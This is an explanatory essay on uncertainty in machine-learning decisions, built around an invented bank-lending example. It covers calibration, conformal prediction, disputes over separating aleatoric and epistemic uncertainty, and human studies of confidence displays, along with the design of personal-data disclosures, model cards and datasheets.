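| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |

For Ben, each model's prediction is fairly confident, since H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.469, but the predictions contradict each other. For Ana, all the models predict a probability of 0.5.

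The bank's best choice depends on its options. Bhatt and colleagues describe the standard rule from decision theory, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If the bank earns $1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $6,000 when it isn't, it should lend only when the chance of default is below one in seven. At a default probability of 0.5, it would lose an average of $2,500 per loan, so it should refuse both applicants if it has to decide at once. The rule uses only the average probability, so the disagreement about Ben doesn't affect the decision.

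The disagreement matters if the bank can find out more before deciding. If Ben's true chance of default is 0.1, lending to him would earn the bank $300 on average. If it is 0.9, the bank would lose $5,300 on average. If both are equally likely, the bank could gain 0.5 × $300 = $150 on average by finding out which is correct, because it would then lend only if the chance were 0.1. It should be willing to spend up to that amount on a loan officer's review, and more if the answer would also apply to future applicants. Repayment records from people like Ben would be especially useful. In the example of functions A and B, one repayment cuts the mutual information from 0.531 to 0.211 bits, and a second cuts it to 0.030.

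More records of the same kind would do little to reduce the uncertainty about Ana, because the models already agree. The bank should instead look for a new feature, such as job security, that separates likely defaulters from the rest, or limit its possible loss, for example by offering a smaller loan. If neither is possible, it should refuse the loan. Ben has more reason to ask for a review, because his rejection reflects the bank's lack of knowledge more than any established risk.

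*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and its losses. Entropy is the right measure for someone whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. A bank's losses are in money, so the $150 is more relevant to it than the 0.531 bits.

### Is a decision a constant divided by confidence?

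Hosain and colleagues propose a much simpler relationship between uncertainty and decisions. They define confidence as C = P(model | D), the probability of the model given the data. Their decision function gives 1 if the predicted probability of the positive class is above a threshold, and 0 if it is below. They then state that the two are inversely proportional:

decision = k / C,

where k is a constant. They offer no derivation, and the formula is incompatible with their own definitions.

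A thresholded decision is either 0 or 1. When k is positive, the formula k/C never gives 0, so it can't produce a negative decision, and it gives 1 only when C equals k. For example, with k = 0.5 and a confidence C of 0.8, it gives 0.625, which is not a valid decision.

The probability of a model given the data also doesn't measure confidence in any one prediction, because it is the same for every applicant. In the earlier example, the bank was 90% sure of function A after one repayment, but A might still give some other applicant a 50% chance of default. The definition has a further problem with neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, so the Bayesian calculation gives each exact setting of the weights a probability density rather than a probability, and a density can be greater than 1.

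Their threshold rule is sound on its own. The bank's one-in-seven cut-off is an example of it, calculated from the costs of the possible mistakes. Where confidence is low, the bank can add a third option, which is to refer the application to a person.

### Checking the probabilities

Uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are accurate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each loan applicant in a large group a 20% chance of default, about 20% of them should default. Bhatt and colleagues consider calibration a precondition for transparency, because badly calibrated estimates give people false information.

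To check calibration, the bank can take past loans that it did not use in training and sort them into bins by predicted probability. Here is an invented example with 200 loans:

| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 8 | 8% | 3 points |
| 20% | 60 | 15 | 25% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of loans in each bin:

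ECE = (100/200) × 0.03 + (60/200) × 0.05 + (40/200) × 0.10 = 0.05.

On average, the predictions are off by five percentage points. This result depends on how the bins are chosen. If the bank merges the lower two rows of the table, the average prediction in the merged bin is 32% and the observed rate is 31%. The underestimates now cancel most of the overestimates, and the ECE falls to 0.02 even though the model hasn't changed.

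The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If the predicted probability of default is 5%, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the borrower repays and 0.9025 if she defaults. Lower scores are better, and the score for the 200 loans is 0.144.

A calibrated model can still be useless. Of the 200 borrowers, 39 (19.5%) defaulted. A model that gave every borrower a 19.5% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it could not help the bank choose between them. Its Brier score would be 0.157, worse than that of the miscalibrated model, because the Brier score also depends on how well predictions separate defaulters from other borrowers. A provider that reports only a low calibration error has therefore not shown that its model is useful.

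Poor calibration is often easy to improve. In temperature scaling, developers use separate data to find one number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme. The outcome with the highest probability stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the method as strong and requiring almost no extra effort.

### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes how well a model's probabilities matched past outcomes. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible outcomes, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the true one. In its simplest form, a bank that wants to be right 90% of the time would proceed as follows:

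1. Set aside some past loans that the model was not trained on, say 99.
2. Give each loan a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. Surprising outcomes get high scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. (For n loans and a permitted error rate α, this is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3.

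An applicant with a 10% chance of default gets the set {repay}. Ana and Ben both get {repay, default}, which means the bank doesn't know whether either will repay.

The guarantee depends on the new applicant being interchangeable with the 99 past borrowers. If she is, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th score, in which case her true outcome is in the set. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, the guarantee holds for any underlying model. However, a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

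The guarantee is an average over all cases and doesn't necessarily hold for any particular group. Suppose that 900 of a bank's 1,000 applicants are over 25, and their sets contain the true outcome 95% of the time, while the sets for the 100 younger applicants contain it only 45% of the time. The sets are then right for 855 + 45 = 900 applicants, which meets the 90% guarantee even though they miss the true outcome for 55 of the 100 younger applicants.

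The 90% doesn't apply to single-outcome sets alone either. If half of all applicants receive sets containing both outcomes, those sets can't be wrong. All the errors then fall on the other half, where up to 20% of the single-outcome sets could be wrong. An applicant who hears that the bank's method is "90% reliable" could easily misunderstand what this means for her.

### New conditions and small groups

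Calibration checks and conformal guarantees both assume that new cases resemble the ones used for checking. A bank that checked its model in prosperous years can't rely on those checks in a recession, when people with the same incomes and balances may default more often. Gillis and Trappenberg report that a calibrated model can make wrong predictions with high confidence when the data change, and that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model will behave on changed data. In tests with increasingly corrupted images, ensembles deteriorated least, but they also deteriorated. Providers should therefore test their uncertainty estimates on changed data before relying on them.

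Errors in a model's probabilities for a small group are hard to detect, even when nothing changes. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and the model's probabilities for it are off by 30 points, the error adds at most 0.3 points to the overall calibration error. Checking the group separately may not help much. If the model gives each of 20 people a 20% chance of default, the bank should expect four defaults, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to seven, or 5% to 35%. With 2,000 people, the range narrows to about 18% to 22%. Bhatt and colleagues warn that existing samples may be too small even to show whether a bias exists.

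They suggest using epistemic uncertainty to find such groups. A credit-limit model's predictions might be very uncertain for people with extremely low incomes, because few appear in its training data, and the company could have a person review those applications. This is sensible as long as the uncertainty estimate rises for people who are poorly represented in the training data.

Calibration also depends on which outcome someone chose to record. Bhatt and colleagues cite a health algorithm whose developers used medical expenses as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm severely underestimated illness among Black patients, and even perfectly calibrated predictions of expenses would not have revealed this.

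### Can the two kinds be separated?

The comparison of Ana and Ben assumes that expected entropy measures noise and mutual information measures ignorance. Research from 2024 to 2026 challenges both assumptions.

Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical case like Ben's, in which only two models remain plausible, one giving a probability of 0 and the other 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible, because the data have ruled out everything in between. Under another common definition, it depends on how much training data lies near the case, so the two predictions alone don't determine it.

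The standard formula also performs poorly in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a pair of estimators with a correlation of only 0.15, one of them designed to detect unfamiliar images. Using a separate estimator for each kind of uncertainty may therefore work better than splitting a single total.

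A more serious problem for the bank is that models can agree and all be wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper called *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with a known true function and noise level. One region had almost no noise, but the function there was hard to learn, and all the networks got it wrong in a similar way. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty in that region was high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, the reverse of the truth. If the bank's four models share a flaw, Ana's repayment may look like a coin toss when a better model could predict it well.

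Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Suppose the bank has lent only to people with balances above $5,000, and their behaviour reveals nothing about anyone else. Among people with lower balances, the default rate is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. The mutual information for an applicant with a lower balance is 0.531 bits, the same as for Ben. A million more loans to the usual customers would not reduce it, but a few loans to people with lower balances would.

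The bank therefore has to know whether it needs more data or different data, and it can't learn this from a single measure of epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters especially in lending, because a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it keeps refusing everyone with a low balance, it will never collect the data that could show it was wrong.

Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem with these same probabilities. When training covers many instances, the best available prediction is 0.5, since the true rate is 10% in half of them and 90% in the rest. All the networks learned to predict 0.5. Their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.531 bits. After good training, the ensemble's disagreement therefore no longer distinguished Ben's case from Ana's. Calibration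 checks would not reveal the problem, because predictions of 0.5 match the overall frequency.

Networks trained once on a fixed set of data can have the opposite problem. For a simple class of linear models, Young proves that the amount of disagreement depends on how widely the developers spread the random starting weights, so it can be far too high or far too low. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the disagreement caused by randomness in training with the disagreement caused by which data were sampled. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the part due to the data averaged only 11% of the part due to training. The paper presents this as an advantage of ensembles, because they capture the larger part. But much of the apparent uncertainty about an applicant could then come from randomness in training, and might shrink if the bank trained more networks.

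Strong disagreement among the networks is still a good reason to review an application, but agreement is weak evidence that the bank knows enough. The bank could also tell applicants how many past borrowers were similar to them. This count is cruder than mutual information and depends on how the bank defines similarity, but it doesn't shrink just because the networks all give the same answer.

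## Showing uncertainty to the people who decide

An uncertainty estimate can be accurate and still fail to help the person who receives it. Suppose a loan officer reads that an applicant has a 20% chance of default. She may understand this to mean that about 20 of every 100 such applicants will default. She may also follow the model when it is probably correct and check it when it isn't. And she may make better decisions than she would have without the number. Researchers have measured all three outcomes and often find that one improves while the others don't.

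### Ways of presenting an estimate

The bank could give the loan officer the same estimate in several forms:

| Format | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Probability | 20% chance of default |
| Frequency | 20 of every 100 similar applicants default |
| Interval | 10% to 35% chance of default |
| Set of possible answers | {repay} |
| Verbal label | Likely to repay |
| Abstention | The model refers this application to you |

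Probabilities are precise, but many people find them hard to understand. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. People also tend to overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones, and they prefer an 80% chance of survival to the equivalent 20% chance of death. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend stating the chances of both outcomes.

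A frequency expresses a probability as a count of people, so a designer can draw 20% as a grid of 100 figures with 20 coloured in. However, some readers pay too much attention to the first number and judge 10 in 100 to be riskier than 1 in 10. Using the same denominator throughout avoids this.

Verbal labels take the least effort to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Readers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took "very likely" to mean a probability of about 60%, when the panel meant more than 90%. Intervals are also ambiguous when unlabelled, because an error bar could show a standard deviation, a 95% interval or something else.

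Prediction sets leave out information that the decision may depend on. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set does not show how credible each of its members is, so the decision-maker must find her own way to choose between them. Even a set with one member can mislead. Under the conformal procedure described earlier, an applicant with a 20% chance of default and one with a 10% chance both get the set {repay}. With its earlier cut-off of one in seven (about 14%), the bank should lend only to the second applicant, because it would lose $400 on average by lending to the first.

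When a model abstains from uncertain cases, a loan officer doesn't have to interpret a number, because the bank has already chosen the threshold for abstaining. That threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated. If a hospital's system passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong, an underconfident model will waste the doctor's time on cases it had right, and an overconfident one will keep cases it should have passed on.

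### An interval that includes too much

Bhatt and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer and gives a 95% interval around each prediction. For many healthy patients, the interval might include early-stage cancer. Doctors could then decide that the model is too imprecise to use and override it every time, even if its predictions were good.

For example, suppose the model scores patients from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more means early-stage cancer. For one healthy patient it predicts 2.6, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 4.6, so it includes scores that indicate cancer, although the predicted chance of cancer is only 8%. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the predicted values, might have been more appropriate.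 In this example it runs from 1.9 to 3.3, entirely within the healthy range.

The narrower interval may keep doctors from dismissing the model, but it doesn't reduce the model's uncertainty. It omits a quarter of the predicted values at each end, so a patient with a 20% chance of cancer could also get an interval containing only healthy values. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, a doctor should act on any chance of cancer above about 1%, so the patient with an 8% chance needs further tests. The interquartile range would suit a doctor who wants to know the most likely stage, but the probability of cancer would be more useful than either interval for deciding whom to test.

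### Better trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they made a prediction for each of 40 people and then chose between their own prediction and an AI model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

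Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" for similar people. They chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when confidence was below 60%. Participants who did not see the confidence scores trusted the model about equally at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on people who decided whether to delegate a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

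The final answers did not become detectably more accurate. Unaided participants were right 65% of the time and the model was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and even where the model's confidence was low, participants' own predictions were no better than the model's.

In an invented example with the same overall accuracies, the model's confidence is high for 100 cases and low for another 100. Two people, Carla and Dev, both follow the model on the high-confidence cases and use their own judgement on the rest.

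| Correct answers | Model | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases where the model is confident | 90 | 75 | 55 |
| 100 cases where the model is unsure | 60 | 55 | 75 |
| Total when working alone | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Total when using the model's confidence | – | 145 (72.5%) | 165 (82.5%) |

Carla would do better to always follow the model, because she is less accurate than the model even on cases where it is uncertain. Dev is no more accurate than Carla on his own, but he gains a great deal from the confidence scores. Confidence scores can help people see when the model is likely to be wrong, but people need their own knowledge to correct it. A bank that shows the scores to its loan officers should therefore check how accurate the officers are on the model's uncertain cases.

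Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tested feature attributions, which show how much each fact raised or lowered a prediction. In theory, people might notice when no fact had a strong effect and trust the prediction less. The attributions had no detectable effect on trust or accuracy, though only nine people saw them, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, people who saw confidence scores switched to the model's prediction significantly more often than people who saw attributions.

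### Combining two kinds of confidence

The format of a confidence score can affect how people use it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had laypeople judge 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them cancerous, with advice from a model that classified 12 of the 15 correctly. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, which came with no confidence score, a raw probability, a calibrated probability or a calibrated frequency. The calibrated probability had no significant advantage over the raw one, but participants may have had little improvement to notice, since calibration had only reduced the model's average error from 11 to 6 percentage points on 50 test images. The calibrated frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the advice and made them less inclined to stick with their first answer.

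Even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to combine with one's own judgement. Suppose a model gives each of 200 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and 140 of them do repay. A loan officer who has read the files trusts 100 of the applicants, of whom 90 repay, and doubts the other 100, of whom 50 repay. The 70% is correct on average, but it is too low for the applicants she trusts and too high for the others, and she can't tell from the screen by how much.

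*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations even a perfectly rational person cannot always make the best decision from calibrated confidence scores. One remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence, so that the officer would see 90% or 50% depending on how confident they already were. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 703 people playing an online card game and found that the adjusted scores made the AI's help more useful. The method requires people to record their own confidence over many cases, which is harder to arrange in a bank than in a card game.

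The method also works best if the person's confidence is independent of the model's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. If the officer feels sure only because the screen shows 95%, her confidence adds no information.

People may also be able to learn what a badly calibrated score means. In one condition of the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could still have judged with 97% accuracy whether the AI was right. Participants received feedback after every answer, however, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

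### Experiments with prediction sets

Prediction sets give people alternatives to consider, and their size shows how uncertain the model is. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested them on 450 people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers in no particular order, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often.

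In all three tasks, people gave more correct answers with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three labels. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed ones. When the researchers enlarged the average conformal set from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did best when the set had only one label.

That last result suggests that sets had the advantage because a set with one member reveals the model's best answer, while an unordered list of three never shows which answer that is. The experiment had no group that saw only the best answer, so it can't show whether sets are better than an ordinary prediction. On emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets.

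Participants picked an answer from the conformal set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the right one. For emotions, both rates were 92%. This match may reflect well-judged reliance, but it could also occur if people rejected sets that contained the right answer and accepted sets that didn't.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Depending on their group, participants saw no prediction, only the model's top label with a confidence score, its top ten labels with scores, or a prediction set. Twelve of the 16 images were distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow, to imitate conditions the model had not been trained for.

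Overall, unaided participants were right 41% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. On easy distorted images, every display contained the right label, but accuracy was 89.6% with one label and only 79.5% with a set. The extra labels gave people more opportunities to choose wrongly. Results for the hard distorted images varied much more:

| Average size of the prediction set | No prediction | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
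|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets helped a lot in the first row, where the model's top label was always wrong. In the second row, people with sets did no better than people without any prediction, and people with the other displays did worse. The sets contained the right label for 90% of these images, but participants found it only about half the time. The conformal guarantee doesn't extend to distorted images like these, so coverage could be lower in other settings.

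These studies measure decisions by accuracy, which Hullman and colleagues consider inadequate. A doctor who sees a skin condition that is probably psoriasis may be right to test for melanoma anyway, because missing a melanoma is so dangerous, but her decision would be scored as wrong if only correct labels counted. Participants in the skin-lesion experiment similarly leaned towards false alarms, which may have been sensible.

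### Unequal help for different groups

A conformal guarantee can hold on average but not for a particular group, such as the bank's younger applicants. The usual remedy is to calibrate the sets separately for each group, so that every group's sets contain the true answer equally often. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) that this can make outcomes less equal.

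Each of 600 people did one of three tasks: identifying occupations from photographs, identifying them from written biographies, or recognising emotions in speech. In the photograph task, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for pictures of younger people and by 8% for pictures of older people. With separately calibrated sets, the odds rose by 37% for pictures of younger people and fell by 9% for pictures of older people, though the fall was not statistically significant. The gap between the groups that gained most and least also widened in the other two tasks.

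The cause is the size of the sets. If the model is less accurate for a group, its sets must contain more labels to include the right answer more often, and people make more mistakes with longer lists. In the bank's case, separate calibration would give more young applicants the set {repay, default}, which does not help a loan officer decide.

The researchers recommend making the sets equally large for each group instead. That may be reasonable when the coverage rates are fairly close, as in these experiments, where the largest gap with ordinary sets was about 11 percentage points. It would be hard to justify in the earlier example, where the sets for young applicants contained the correct answer only 45% of the time. A short list that usually omits the correct answer is worse than a long one, and the better solution is a model that predicts more accurately for the group.

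### When the model abstains

Designers often assume that people will decide as they normally would if a model withholds an unreliable prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them.

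The clinicians worked without AI on the first three patients. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while 134 saw a version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the system more realistic. So the experiment tested how clinicians respond when a model abstains, not whether uncertainty estimates can find a model's errors.

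For diagnoses the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong prediction. Abstention restored some of the lost accuracy, but it also made clinicians fail to treat conditions significantly more often than without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

All the clinicians in the abstention group had ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have rated the condition as likely. Some may still have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the condition was absent, especially when the model gave predictions for the other two conditions. Understanding the message therefore doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use it correctly. In acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment, so average accuracy could improve while patients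 fare worse.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment with wildlife conservation data, had a more encouraging result. People became more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. That AI withheld its whole output for a case, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions and not others.

### Does showing uncertainty lower trust?

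A provider might object that admitting uncertainty will drive people away from a good system. The breast cancer case shows one way this could happen, and some evidence supports the concern. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which reports of high uncertainty in a model's inputs reduced people's trust too much. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports interviews about a tool that forecasts staffing needs, in which only five of 44 coded remarks about the uncertainty display were positive. One participant asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" People who don't understand the display can hardly use it to decide when to trust the forecast.

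Other studies found that trust stayed the same or rose. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, people who saw confidence scores followed the model more often overall. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes earlier research in which people took better precautions with weather maps that showed intervals than with maps that showed single forecasts, and were just as willing to use the interval maps again. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they took about 39 seconds per scan instead of 45.

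The objection therefore seems too general. People need not lose trust in a model if they can read the display and it shows high confidence where that is justified. Where the model is unreliable, the display is meant to reduce their trust.

Higher trust is not necessarily good either. The physicians' ratings and faster reviews don't show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes. In ten experiments on checking facts in AI-written text, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too heavily on an assistant that gave its verdict with a confidence score, but not on one that gave only search results and quoted evidence.

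## Designing disclosures for the people who receive them

An organisation can give a person all the information she is entitled to in a form she can't understand. A refused loan applicant might ask for her record and find the entry "bal: 400000". Unless she knows that the bank stores amounts in cents, she can't tell whether the entry matches her actual balance of $4,000. An accurate explanation of the lending rule, or of how uncertain a prediction is, can be just as hard for her to understand.

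### What twenty services sent

Norval and colleagues collected real examples of the problem. They used 20 popular services for a while, including music streaming, exercise tracking, news and food delivery apps. Then they requested the personal data each service held on them, either through their legal right of access or with the service's own download tool.

Most services sent several files in formats designed for software. The files often contained database keys and scrambled identifiers that mean nothing outside the company's systems. Related facts were in separate files, so a run might be in one and its route in another. Some numbers had no units.

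An invented entry in this style might read "start: 1650873600, duration: 1815, distance: 5008, route: 7f3a9c". The start time is the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970, and the duration is also in seconds. The distance is probably in metres, since 5,008 feet would be less than a mile in half an hour. The last item is a key to the coordinates in another file. A user who works all this out learns that she ran five kilometres on the morning of 25 April 2022.

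Norval and colleagues did not choose a representative sample of services, but earlier studies had also found such disclosures fragmented and technical.

### Four tests of useful information

Norval and colleagues apply four tests, which they take from earlier research on accountability for automated decisions. For a refused loan applicant, the tests would work roughly like this:

- Information is relevant if it bears on what the recipient may want to hold the organisation to account for. The applicant needs the balance the bank used more than a log of her visits to its website.
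- It is accurate if it is correct, complete and properly representative. A list of true facts fails this test if it omits a debt that lowered her score.
- It is proportionate if it matches the level of knowledge she needs. To check her record, she needs three numbers and not the bank's source code.
- It is comprehensible if she can understand it herself. An engineer's ability to read it is not enough.

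The tests can conflict, because a more complete disclosure is usually longer and harder to read. Their results also depend on the recipient. A regulator investigating discrimination needs thousands of records, which would be useless to a single applicant.

Norval and colleagues propose treating a disclosure as a user interface, which means finding out what recipients want to do with the information, building something that lets them do it, and testing whether it works. Many companies already employ people with these skills but have them work only on products.

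A disclosure's layout affects how people interpret its content. Norval and colleagues draw on Johanna Drucker, who studies how visual forms convey knowledge. She observes that a static table can make its categories look strict and unchangeable. If an app guesses that a user is under stress and lists the guess in a table beside her date of birth, she may mistake it for a recorded fact.

### Document engineering in six steps

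To show how an organisation could build such a disclosure, Norval and colleagues adapted document engineering, a method for designing the documents that businesses exchange. It usually turns documents that people read into structures that software can process, but they used it to turn such structures into documents that people can read.

Their example was an invented fitness app that records exercise and streams music. It also infers users' shopping and eating preferences and their physical and mental well-being, and uses these inferences to target advertisements. The method has six steps:

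1. **Analyse the contexts of use.** The designers identify who will receive the disclosure, what they may want from it and what the law requires. The four tests belong here.
2. **Analyse business processes.** The designers establish what data the organisation holds and how it groups them. From the 20 services, Norval and colleagues derived 16 categories, such as activity data, search history, private messages and inferences about the user.
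3. **Analyse the documents.** The designers examine the content and structure of existing disclosures and compare them with the app that users know. This step exposed the separated files and the missing units.
4. **Assemble components.** The designers bring related data together in a form that suits them. For the fitness app, the researchers joined each exercise session to its coordinates and drew the route on a map. They plotted pace over time, converted timestamps into dates, and added short notes on how the app used the data.
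5. **Assemble the document.** The designers arrange the components into a whole. The prototype was a set of linked web pages about the user's account, activities and advertising profile.
6. **Implement it.** The organisation releases the disclosure in a form that people can download and keep, and revises it as the app, its users and the law change.

The first step probably matters most, and an organisation that guesses what people want can easily get it wrong. When Norval and colleagues later asked their participants to rank reasons for requesting their data, 64% put making sure the company stored no unwanted data among their top three. Half included concern about the organisation or distrust of it. Only 14% included moving the data to another service, and 10% included keeping an archive, although files made for software are best suited to these two purposes.

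Designers can also ask recipients what a disclosure should contain before building it. CDT's *User Insights into Recommendation Algorithm Reporting* (2022) studied what social media users thought reports on recommendation algorithms should include, what they should minimise and what language they should use. It then explored four prototypes, covering data about the user's own activity, the platform's inferences, how the algorithm works, and how data moves on and off the platform.

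### Testing the designed version

Norval and colleagues recruited 123 people in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine they had requested their data from the fitness app. Each person saw the same information in two versions, in random order. One imitated the files that real services send, and the other was the designed prototype.

With each version, participants tried to find out when they had accepted the terms of service, how far they had run in a given session, and why they had seen a given advertisement. After each answer, they reported how certain they were. They also rated each version on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. In earlier research, systems that people called "poor" averaged about 36, and "good" ones about 71.

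| Median result | Imitation of current practice | Designed version |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, all ratings | 25 | 87.5 |
| Usability, version seen first | 32.5 | 80 |
| Same, people with little or no technical knowledge | 25 | 72.5 |
| Same, people with advanced or expert knowledge | 43.75 | 80 |
| Questions answered out of 3, version seen first | 2 | 3 |
| Questions answered "very certain", version seen first | 1 | 3 |

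Almost all participants (98%) preferred the designed version. Even the technical experts rated the raw files barely better than poor. Some participants called the information the app had "spooky" or "invasive", and one decided against buying an Apple Watch.

The study shows that current practice is bad and that ordinary design work can improve it a great deal, but it doesn't show how much people understood. It measured how confident participants felt and did not report whether their answers were correct, and a polished page could make people confident in wrong answers. The comparison also can't show which changes helped, because the map, the units and the grouping all changed at once. Someone with a grievance against a real company might search the data differently from a paid participant with an invented app. The most common reason for making a request was to find out whether the app stored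 unwanted data, but no participant had to do this.

A more important limit for functional transparency is that the disclosure contained personal data, not a model's rule. A user who finds her running distance knows one input to the system. Only the question about the advertisement came close to covering how the system turns inputs into outputs. Norval and colleagues accept that details of machine-learning models may be harder to present in this way.

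A designed disclosure also gives the organisation more control over what people notice. The fitness app could open with a cheerful map of the user's runs and put its guesses about her mental health four pages later. Norval and colleagues warn of such "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests. They therefore want organisations to supply the raw data as well. Most people won't open the files, but a few experts can use them to check whether the readable version is misleading.

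### Model cards and datasheets

Norval and colleagues suggest that two existing kinds of document could help to describe machine-learning systems. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and describes how its creators produced it and what it is suitable for. A model card accompanies a trained model and summarises its intended use, how its developers evaluated it, how well it performed and where its limits lie. Both originated as ways for developers to inform one another, so they leave a refused applicant with many of her questions:

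| Document | What it describes | Who can use it most easily | What the applicant would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data disclosure | The bank's record of her | The applicant, if it is well designed | The lending rule |
| Datasheet | The past loans used in training | Developers choosing or checking data | What the model learned from them |
| Model card | The model's purpose, performance and limits | Developers and buyers choosing a model | What the bank recorded about her and why it refused her |

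Mei and colleagues value datasheets mainly because they let developers and providers describe their own systems honestly. A loan applicant could benefit indirectly, since a datasheet recording that nearly all the past borrowers were over 30 gives the bank's staff reason to distrust predictions about a 19-year-old. A model card could help a self-employed applicant more directly by stating that the model isn't suitable for self-employed people. She could then ask for a human decision without knowing anything about the formula.

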